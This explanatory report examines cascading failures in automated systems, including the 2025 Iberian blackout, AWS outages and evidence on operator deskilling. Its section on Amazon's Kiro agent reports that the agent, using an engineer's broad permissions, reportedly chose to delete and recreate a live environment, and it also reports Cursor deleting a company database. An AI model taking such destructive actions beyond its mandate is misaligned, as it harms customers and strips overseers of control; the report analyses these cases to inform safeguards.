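At 12:03, power and voltage across the peninsula began to swing about every 1.6 seconds. The final report traced this oscillation to a converter, an electronic device that connects sources such as solar panels to the grid. A second oscillation began at 12:19, in which distant parts of the European grid swung against each other about every five seconds. In 1996, a similar oscillation grew until it blacked out much of the western United States.

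Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol. They reduced exports from Spain to France, set the direct-current link between the countries to a fixed power and reconnected lines within Spain. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators reconnected 11 lines and that damping, a measure of how quickly an oscillation dies away, rose from near zero to about 6 per cent in the first episode and 4 per cent in the second.

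The same measures raised the voltage. A high-voltage line supplies reactive power simply by being switched on, and absorbs some when current flows through it. Albustami and Taha, in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025, revised 2026), give equations for both effects. In simplified form, the net supply is

BV² − XI²,

where V is the voltage, I the current, and B and X are properties of the line. Suppose that a line supplies 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 40, a net supply of 20. If its current halves, it absorbs only a quarter as much, or 10 megavars, and its net supply rises to 50. Reducing exports lowered the current on lines, and reconnecting lines added more sources of reactive power.

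The oscillations also included periods of low voltage, when operators had disconnected shunt reactors. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected 5 lines and twice changed the voltage setpoint of the direct-current link.

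Control rooms usually have software that simulates what would happen if a component failed, but it typically runs only every 5 to 15 minutes, so its latest results are out of date after a burst of switching. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish operators had or what those tools predicted. It also questions why nobody started more hydroelectric generators, which could have helped with both the oscillations and the voltage. ENTSO-E considers the measures successful against the oscillations and notes that the voltage was still within its permitted range afterwards.

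### The last minute and a half

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | The voltage begins to rise quickly, and over the next 48 seconds large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects plants that were producing 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing another 928 megawatts |
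| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The remaining alternating-current lines to neighbouring countries disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

Because the large plants ran at a fixed power factor, they absorbed less reactive power when they reduced their output. Albustami and Taha calculate that absorption fell by about 100 megavars, which pushed up a voltage that was already rising. Many small rooftop solar systems also disconnected. The loss of the Granada transformer removed a further 165 megavars of absorption.

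The voltage on the grid side of that transformer was 417.9 kilovolts, below the usual European limit of 420. EPRI thinks the fast rise had most likely produced a higher voltage on the plants' side, where the protection acted. A tap changer can correct the difference, but it typically waits 10 to 60 seconds before its first move. An operator could therefore see an acceptable voltage on the grid while a plant was about to disconnect.

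Albustami and Taha also give a condition for one disconnection to cause the next. Leaving out the transformer's effect, it is

S × Q ≥ h,

where Q is the absorption lost, S is the rise in a neighbouring plant's voltage for each megavar lost, and h is the margin left before the neighbour disconnects. Suppose S is 0.03 kilovolts per megavar. Losing 165 megavars then raises the neighbour's voltage by about 5 kilovolts. A plant with a margin of 4 kilovolts disconnects and takes its own absorption with it, while a plant with a margin of 15 stays connected.

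Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, which left a margin of five kilovolts at most. Disconnecting protected each plant's equipment from dangerously high voltage, but some plants disconnected sooner than the rules allowed. Their protection was set to act below the required level, or without the delay that would have let a short peak pass.

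### Why nobody could act at the end

22 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism. The final report, as Albustami and Taha cite it, concludes that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Spare reactors were available, but an operator had to decide to connect each one and then carry out the switching.

Operators also lacked information they needed to act sooner. pv magazine reports that they had no live display of the gap between the reactive power required of generators and the amount they supplied. Operators also had little visibility of rooftop solar systems. An engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* says investigators could not obtain records of some disconnections because the plants' owners said they did not keep any.

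The automatic defence plans worked as designed but did not prevent the blackout. They disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls, which helps when there is too little generation. This time the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers can raise it further by reducing the current on the lines. EPRI suspects this made the overvoltage worse. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the blackout the first of its kind, so the designers had prepared for a different emergency.

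The official incident scale did not fit the event either. Voltages in Spain were more than 10 per cent too high for 16 seconds, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the final report. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it recorded none in Spain. It also did not count the earlier oscillations as violations.

Restoring the grid took until 00:22 in Portugal and about 04:00 in Spain. Crews restarted some power stations without outside electricity, a procedure called a black start. They extended supply from these stations and from the connections to France and Morocco. Attempts to build up supply locally failed in several Spanish regions. Telephone systems at some power stations and local grid companies also failed, which slowed coordination.

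### What the panel recommended

The panel's recommendations are voluntary. The main ones are:

- Wind and solar plants should respond to the voltage wherever possible instead of using a fixed power factor.
- Shunt reactors should switch automatically.
- Spain should keep its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, like its neighbours.
- Grid companies should check that plants' protection settings match the rules, and investigate unexpected disconnections even on ordinary days.
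- Plants should change their output more gradually.
- Defence plans should be able to respond to fast changes in voltage.

The panel also wants grid companies to have a live view of their reactive-power reserves, and black-start tests at least every three years.

A grid can apply a rate limit by requiring generators to change their output gradually. EPRI gives the example of Denmark, which limits changes in the output of groups of generators to between 1 and 20 per cent of their capacity per minute. At 10 per cent, a plant at full output needs ten minutes to shut down, which may be long enough for an operator to connect a reactor. But the limit applies to planned changes, and a plant still disconnects at once if its protection acts.

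Spain had already changed its rules on 12 June 2025 so that renewable plants could help control voltage, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*. Red Eléctrica (2026) insists that it "did not fail" and that the report found no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout. The panel did not try to assign liability. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, told reporters that there was "no single cause", according to Euronews (2026).

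### What the two failures have in common

| | AWS | Iberia |
|---|---|---|
| Action that made sense locally | Health checks removed machines that did not respond | Plants disconnected when their voltage was too high |
| Harmful sum | Too few machines to carry the traffic | Too little absorption of reactive power |
| Stale or missing information | An old freshness check, and failed tests of healthy machines | Old simulation results, and no view of voltages inside plants |
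| Recovery by hand | Engineers repaired the directory, emptied queues and switched off failover | Operators and plant crews rebuilt the grid in sections |

In both cases, removing one component put more strain on the others, which triggered further removals. However, not every step was locally correct. Enactor A wrongly overwrote a new plan with an old one, and some Spanish plants had the wrong protection settings.

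An emergency switch helps only if the system can run safely without the automation it turns off. The AWS engineers had hours to work, and the machines that automation had removed were healthy, so switching off the failover solved that part of the problem. Spanish operators could not have done the same even with more time, because overvoltage protection prevents real damage. Switching it off might have kept the grid running but burnt out equipment.

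### Do the lessons apply to learned controllers?

The best reason to think so is that neither cascade depended on how the individual rules were produced. If the Planner had been a neural network, a delayed Enactor could still have overwritten a new plan with an old one. A learned controller can also act on old information, which is why the controller in the commercial cooling trial had a time limit on its search.

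Learned controllers could add further difficulties. AWS engineers traced the outage to one check that ran too early, but a learned controller relies on thousands of fitted numbers, with no such line of code to which engineers could trace a failure. Cascades are also rare, so the operating records used to train a controller may not include one. If a company installs the same learned controller at many sites, every copy could make the same mistake at once, as many solar inverters did when the voltage rose.

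Two conventional failures cannot show how often learned controllers would cause a cascade. People study these cases because they were disasters, and the automation had worked well for long periods. A consultant quoted by InfoQ put AWS's availability over the year to 25 October 2025 at 99.84 per cent. The remaining 0.16 per cent is 14 hours, about the length of the October outage. AWS also maintains hundreds of thousands of directory records for services such as DynamoDB, far too many to update by hand.

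Many learned controllers work in systems where a cascade is less likely, such as cooling plants, which warm slowly and have a fallback controller. The two cascades are a closer comparison for voltage control and mobile networks, where one controller's action quickly changes the conditions for its neighbours. Even there, we have little direct evidence, and the agents in the power-network contests faced cascades only in simulation.

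The Iberian blackout also shows that less automation is not always safer. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation among the causes, and the panel wants reactors to switch automatically. A learned controller as fast as the Jiangsu prototype might have helped, but the panel's remedies do not require one. Cortinas described voltage control as "something we've been able to do for decades", according to Science Media Centre Spain.

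The cases offer little evidence about how likely learned controllers are to fail, but they are good reasons to give such controllers the same protections as any other automation. A controller should check that its information is current when it acts. Engineers should test recovery from a complete stop as well as normal running. A safety layer should also account for effects on neighbouring equipment. Albustami and Taha propose a tool of this kind for grids that calculates whether a planned switching action would cause plants to disconnect. On a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points, it flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the short period it examined. If data about a plant's protection are missing, it reports that it cannot declare the plant safe.

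Rate limits are harder to transfer, because the load balancers at AWS needed to act less and the reactors in Spain needed to act faster. A sensible compromise is to limit actions that use up a safety margin, such as removing servers, but not actions that restore it. This is practical for a controller with a few known actions, but much harder for an agent with an engineer's permissions, like the one in the Amazon incident of December 2025. Even with known actions, someone has to work out which margins each one affects. Reconnecting 11 lines in Spain restored the margin against oscillations but used up part of the margin against high voltage, so a limit designed only for oscillations would have allowed all 11 reconnections.

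## The Kiro incident at Amazon: a language-model agent with an engineer's permissions

In December 2025, AWS had an outage while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. It was much smaller than the AWS outage of October 2025. Kiro is built on a language model and can run commands on live systems with the access rights of the person using it, whereas the programs behind the October outage could do little except write and delete directory entries. Amazon and some of its employees disagree about whether Kiro caused the December outage.

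### Two accounts of one outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December. The report relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon published a rebuttal and gave reporters further details.

| | Financial Times, citing employees | Amazon |
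|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Part played by AI | Engineers let the agent resolve an issue without intervention | A coincidence, since any tool or manual action could have done the same |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Seriousness | "Small but entirely foreseeable" | One service in one region, and no customer inquiries |
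| Second incident | Involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool | Did not affect AWS |

The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Amazon and the newspaper agree that the interruption happened, that an AI tool was in use, that the engineer's permissions allowed the damaging change, and that Amazon tightened its controls afterwards. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not mention the deletion, which is the most important detail in the newspaper's account.

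Amazon called the claim that the second incident affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the dispute is about which part of the company was affected.

Amazon wrote an internal review of the December outage, but no public version has been found. The Stack notes that only about one AWS incident a year gets a full public report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records the case, but it relies on press coverage and Amazon's reply, so it is not independent confirmation.

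### Why the approval checks did not stop the agent

Deleting an environment and rebuilding it from a stored description is an ordinary repair in cloud computing, and often the quickest way to clear a fault on a test system. If the system is live, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished. Nobody has published the instruction Kiro received, but if it was simply to fix the fault, rebuilding would have satisfied it, however long the service was down.

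Three checks could have prevented the deletion:

| Check | What it asks | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's prompt | Does the user agree to this action? | The user either agreed or had switched the prompt off |
| AWS's access control | Does this role allow the action? | The role was broader than expected |
| Second-person review | Has another engineer agreed? | The engineers involved did not need a second approval |

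The entry for Kiro's prompt is an inference, because neither side has explained what happened to the prompt. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, while the employees' account suggests that the engineers had let it work without asking. The Financial Times reported that such changes would normally require a second person's approval, and that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions. The access-control system therefore did not distinguish a deletion by Kiro from one by the engineer.

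Users can easily switch the prompt off. Kiro's *Managing tool permissions*, the 2026 instructions for the command-line version, describes a menu with three choices: Yes, Trust and No. "Yes" allows one action. "Trust" can cover anything from one exact command to every use of a tool for the rest of the session. An engineer who trusts the AWS tool so that Kiro can list servers may not be asked later in the session before Kiro deletes one. Another command trusts all tools at once. Kiro's *Security considerations* warns against using it on live systems and makes the user responsible for everything Kiro does. It gives the example of a request to "optimize" servers, which might lead Kiro to shut them down.

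Permissions are a firmer control because they do not depend on anyone reading a prompt. In guidance published in April 2026, AWS recommends separate, narrower roles for agents. A company can also attach a permission boundary to a role, which sets the most that the role can ever allow:

effective permissions = role's permissions ∩ permission boundary.

The symbol ∩ means that an action has to be in both sets. If an engineer's role allows {view, update, delete} and the boundary is {view, update}, an agent using that role can view and update but not delete, whatever the agent concludes or the engineer clicks.

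### Was it a problem of access or of autonomy?

Amazon called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". There is a good argument for this, because the agent could not have deleted the environment if its role had been narrower, and a tired engineer or a faulty script with the same broad role could also have deleted it. Review by a second person would probably have caught the deletion whoever proposed it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

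The argument for blaming the agent's autonomy starts from the reason engineers have broad permissions. According to AWS's own guidance, companies design such roles for people, whose judgment serves as a safeguard, and an agent using the same role works at machine speed without that judgment. An engineer who can delete a live environment knows that customers are using it and will seldom delete it to fix a problem. On the employees' account, Kiro chose to do so, and on this argument that decision caused the outage that its permissions had made possible.

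Speed matters even if agents make no more mistakes per action than people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one command in 100,000 is a destructive mistake, whoever gives it. The chance of at least one such mistake in n commands is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

An engineer who gives 20 commands a day for 250 working days gives 5,000 a year, so the chance is about 5 per cent. An agent that gives 1,000 a day gives 250,000 over the same days, and the chance rises to about 92 per cent. Amazon's remark about mistakes is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the company counted them per command, per task or per month.

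Amazon added the safeguards only after the outage, which The Decoder considers awkward for the company's account. This is weak evidence against the account, because a company that blamed access controls would also tighten them afterwards. AWS's guidance is better evidence, because if inherited permissions are more dangerous when an agent has them than when a person does, the agent's involvement was not just a coincidence.

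Amazon is probably right about the remedy, at least for a cost-reporting tool. An agent without permission to delete can't make a wrong deletion, however many commands it gives, and nobody has to understand why it tried to delete something. But this doesn't show that the agent's autonomy played no part in the incident. The remedy also won't work everywhere, because an agent that replaces broken servers needs permission to delete servers. A company can limit that permission to certain machines, but within those limits it still has to rely on the agent's judgment or have someone check it.

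### What Amazon changed

After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. It is also unclear whether the peer reviews each change or only the engineer's access. A colleague reviewing each change might have stopped the deletion, but one who approved the engineer's access once, at the start of a shift, would probably not have known about it.

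AWS's April guidance also advises companies to apply different rules to agents and people. Agents often reach AWS through servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. AWS runs some of these servers itself and marks every request that passes through them, and the caller cannot forge the mark. A company can then block marked requests to delete things while still letting its engineers delete them by hand. However, an agent that can run shell commands can call AWS directly, and those requests carry no mark. AWS acknowledges this gap and relies on roles with narrow permissions to cover it.

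Newer versions of Kiro block certain shell commands that the software cannot analyse well enough to check against the user's rules, according to Kiro's documentation. The software has the agent rewrite such a command instead of asking the user to approve it. This is sensible, because a command too complex for the software to analyse is likely to be hard for a person to judge as well.

The team that runs Kiro's own servers has gone furthest in separating investigation from repair. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that goes off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. An agent with read-only access investigates and posts a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on call reads it and decides what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9 per cent only read information, so the team can restrict the rest without slowing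 most of the work. The agent increasingly drafts repairs as well, but a person has to review them. The post promotes Amazon's product, but the design is good because an agent with read-only access cannot delete anything, even if its diagnosis is wrong and misleads the engineer.

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service meant to reduce the need for human approval. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that companies write rules for their agents and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will follow them. Unlike a test, which covers only the situations that someone tries, a proof covers every situation that the rule describes. If the service works as AWS describes, a rule against deleting live environments would have prevented the deletion in December 2025. But like the limits on Google's cooling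 system, such rules cover only the dangers that someone thought to include.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and prevented customers from checking out, seeing prices or accessing their accounts, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes", and the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*).

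Amazon again disputed the coverage. It said that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 important retail systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule applied to every change, with or without AI. But the report that AI-assisted changes needed senior approval contradicts the denial, so one of them must be wrong.

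According to Amazon, the tool in March only gave advice, and an engineer carried it out. Restricting the tool's permissions would not have helped, because the engineer used their own. The engineer needed to know that the advice came from an old page. Showing the source and its date beside each recommendation would be an easy safeguard against this kind of mistake.

In November 2026, Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI the engineers use (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*). The change may make engineers less tempted to give an agent unsuitable work.

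### Other reports of damage by agents

The evidence for other cases is weaker. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The article wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, and no first-hand account or incident-database entry has been found to support its details. If the nine-second figure is correct, nobody could realistically have intervened.

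Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it benefits from a high number. Calculating a failure rate from this count would also require an estimate of how many tasks agents completed safely.

### What the person approving a patch sees

In November 2026, a series of outages in the United States affected banks, airlines, email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and banking outages to badly implemented software patches (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). AI models had been finding security flaws faster than before, and companies were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work on this alongside 3,000 of its own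 staff.

AI's role in the outages is uncertain. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, which could have come from a patch, and that Microsoft blamed a months-old bug combined with more traffic and less server capacity. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, saw ordinary cascading failures with little in common. The website Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports in a week, the most in a year, but counted only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five.

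None of these accounts describes an agent that installed a patch by itself. People were approving the changes, but Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the approver "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". That is a problem for any safeguard that relies on human approval:

| Decision | What the approver typically sees | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Allow an agent's command | The command | Which live services depend on its target, and whether anyone can undo it |
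| Follow an AI tool's advice | A plausible answer | The source and its date |
| Install a security patch | The flaw and a proposed fix | The systems that the fix affects, with test results |
| Act on the Kiro team's diagnosis | Claims linked to the queries behind them | Time to check the doubtful ones |

Reviewers need time to use better information. Suppose a reviewer has an eight-hour day to approve 40 patches, or 12 minutes each. If each patch affects six connected systems and takes 10 minutes to test against each one, testing it properly takes an hour. The reviewer can test eight patches that day or approve all 40 mostly on trust.

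More reviewers or automatic tests would ease the problem, but slowing down carries its own risk. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff cannot always test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws while testing continues. He compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

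## Operators who lose practice: the evidence on deskilling

Even with enough time and good information, a reviewer has to be able to recognise a bad change, and an operator who takes over from a failed controller has to know how to run the system. People learn both skills largely by doing the work, and automation takes much of that work away. Researchers have worried about this deskilling for more than forty years. The argument that automation causes it is strong, but most of the measurements come from other occupations, and the best-known recent one has serious weaknesses.

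### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the problem for factories and process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. People keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to find the fault.
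3. Both fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner.
4. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.
5. The more reliable the automation is, the less practice operators get, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

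Operators can quickly lose practice when a learned controller takes over their work. In a hypothetical control room, ten operators correct 500 line overloads a year, or 50 each. If a controller then corrects 490 of them, each operator handles only one a year, one that the controller could not solve.

Learned controllers slightly weaken the first step of Bainbridge's argument, because they can do tasks that no engineer could write out as rules. But people must still handle the situations that were missing from the training data. The third step most needs evidence. Bainbridge cites studies of manual control and memory but reports no experiment of her own, and she doesn't establish how fast skills fade.

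She also noted that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If the same is true of learned controllers, a good safety record in their first years is weak evidence about what will happen once the operators with manual experience retire.

### Lost skill, lost awareness and misplaced trust

Deskilling is only one reason an operator may do badly after automation fails. Suppose a learned controller has set the voltages on a grid for two years, using reactors to lower high voltages.

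- Lost skill: the controller fails on a quiet afternoon. The operator knows the state of the grid, but she has not corrected a voltage by hand since the controller arrived. She connects too many reactors, the voltage drops too far, and she disconnects so many that it rises too high again.
- Lost awareness: her colleague practised on a simulator last week. When he takes over, he does not know that the controller has already connected nearly every spare reactor, so he plans a correction that he cannot carry out.
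- Misplaced trust: a third operator has the skill and is watching the screen. A neighbouring company phones to report a high voltage. The screen shows a normal one, because its data stopped updating an hour ago, and he tells the caller to check their meter.

Practice would help the first operator but not the other two. The second needs time or a better display. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but operators don't have that time in an emergency. The third needs some independent sign that his screen has stopped working.

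### The alarm failure of August 2003

Misplaced trust contributed to the blackout that spread from Ohio through parts of the United States and Canada on 14 August 2003. The control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, used conventional software that sounded an alarm when a line disconnected or a reading passed its limit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) describes how that software failed:

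| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm program gets stuck soon afterwards |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects, but no alarm sounds |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, phones about the line, and the operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stuck program moves to the backup server |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails too, and the computer staff start repairs without telling the operators |
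| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed everything, but the alarm program is still stuck |
| 15:32 | The second line disconnects |
| 15:41 | The third line disconnects |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |

A further line disconnected at 16:05, and after that the cascade was difficult or impossible to stop.

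FirstEnergy's system collected accurate readings throughout. Operators could have checked the lines screen by screen if they had known that the alarms had failed, but they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. Staff at a nuclear plant and neighbouring companies, as well as FirstEnergy's own field staff, phoned with information that contradicted this. The pens on the control room's paper charts were drawing flat lines, but the Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed.

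FirstEnergy had nothing to warn it that the alarm system itself had failed. Bainbridge had asked twenty years earlier who would notice such a failure, and had recommended "alarms on alarms" if necessary. Even a simple check might have worked. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the organisation responsible for grid reliability in North America, puts the time before operators suspected the fault at more than 90 minutes. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have arrived in that time. If alarms arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of receiving none in a period t is

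e^(−λt).

With 40 alarms in 90 minutes, the chance of a 20-minute silence is e^(−8.9), or about 1 in 7,000. Real alarms come in bursts, so long silences are more common than this. Still, a program that reported any silence of 20 minutes would have alerted the operators at about 14:35, half an hour before the first of the three lines failed.

A second tool had stopped that day. An analyst at MISO, which coordinated the region's grid, had turned off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid while he fixed a problem with it. He solved the problem but forgot to turn the runs back on before going to lunch. His colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, and the program was not fully working again until 16:04.

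The 2003 failure is good evidence that experienced staff can rely on a tool that has stopped working without alerting them, but it is not evidence of deskilling. NERC found that FirstEnergy had not adequately trained its operators for emergencies, which suggests that they never had some of the skills they needed. NERC also warns against blaming the alarm program alone. All three lines were carrying less than their rated load when they hit trees that the company had let grow too tall, and the computer staff had no formal procedure for telling operators about a failure.

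### Experiments on taking over

Misplaced trust and lost awareness are easier to study than lost skill, because they can develop within hours. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the expert system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide. Their loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from working out the answers to passively receiving them.

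This supports Bainbridge's point about awareness but provides little evidence about skills that fade over years. The measured harm was a delay, which would matter far more on a grid than in a cooling plant.

TenneT, the Dutch grid company, has a tool called GridOptions that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Every operator completed the 11 small tasks, some with help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust was more moderate, at 69. The three operators who rated their workload all gave the lowest possible rating.

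These results are about whether the tool is easy to use. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tests included no poor suggestions from the AI, so they could not show whether operators would catch one. The tests also did not measure whether operators lost skill or could manage without the tool. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing of the exact switching actions because they already knew them. A newcomer who had learned the job with GridOptions might not know them, which bears on Bainbridge's worry about later generations.

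GridOptions only advises operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes the use of such tools in grid control rooms as still "in its infancy" and recommends introducing them step by step to let operators learn and build trust. The framework is connected with AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. The project's report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios. These cover trust, workload and long-term effects on people, but the report gives no results on operators' skills.

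Neither the TenneT evaluation nor AI4REALNET's report is a field study of deskilling among grid, network or data-centre staff, though one may exist. Such a study would be unusual in any occupation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, finds that they rarely measure deskilling.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most direct measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. The usual measure of performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

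Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The team compared examinations done without AI in both the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

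The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After the team adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

Something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Rates fell most at the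 centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Two further figures in the study make lost skill a doubtful explanation. In the second period, examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent from before AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but if AI helps doctors find adenomas, the rate should have risen. A heavier workload or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

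The doctors also kept practising without AI. They still did 47 per cent of their examinations this way, and the total of 648 was not far below the 795 they did before AI was introduced. If AI did cause the fall in detection, a change in attention is more likely than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

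A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
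|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate was significantly different after AI was removed from what it had been before AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss.

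Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people work without AI again. That would be less reassuring for control rooms than for doctors, because a controller is likely to fail while it is in daily use, and the operator then has to perform at once, without several months to readjust.

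*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, finds direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, which it calls an early signal. That seems right. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that AI made the doctors less skilled.

### How far these results carry over

The findings on awareness probably carry over best, because they depend on a person watching while a machine decides, as happens when an operator supervises a learned controller. Control rooms have some protection that laboratory participants may lack, such as colleagues, shift handovers and several independent displays, but FirstEnergy's operators had colleagues and phone calls and still took about an hour and a half to realise that their alarms had stopped.

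The size of the effect in colonoscopy does not apply to closed-loop controllers. In colonoscopy, the AI only marks the screen, and the doctor still handles the instrument and examines the bowel every time. A closed-loop controller takes over the whole task, so its operators could lose far more practice than the Polish doctors did. However, Luo and colleagues' cooling plants had a fallback controller, which a doctor does not have.

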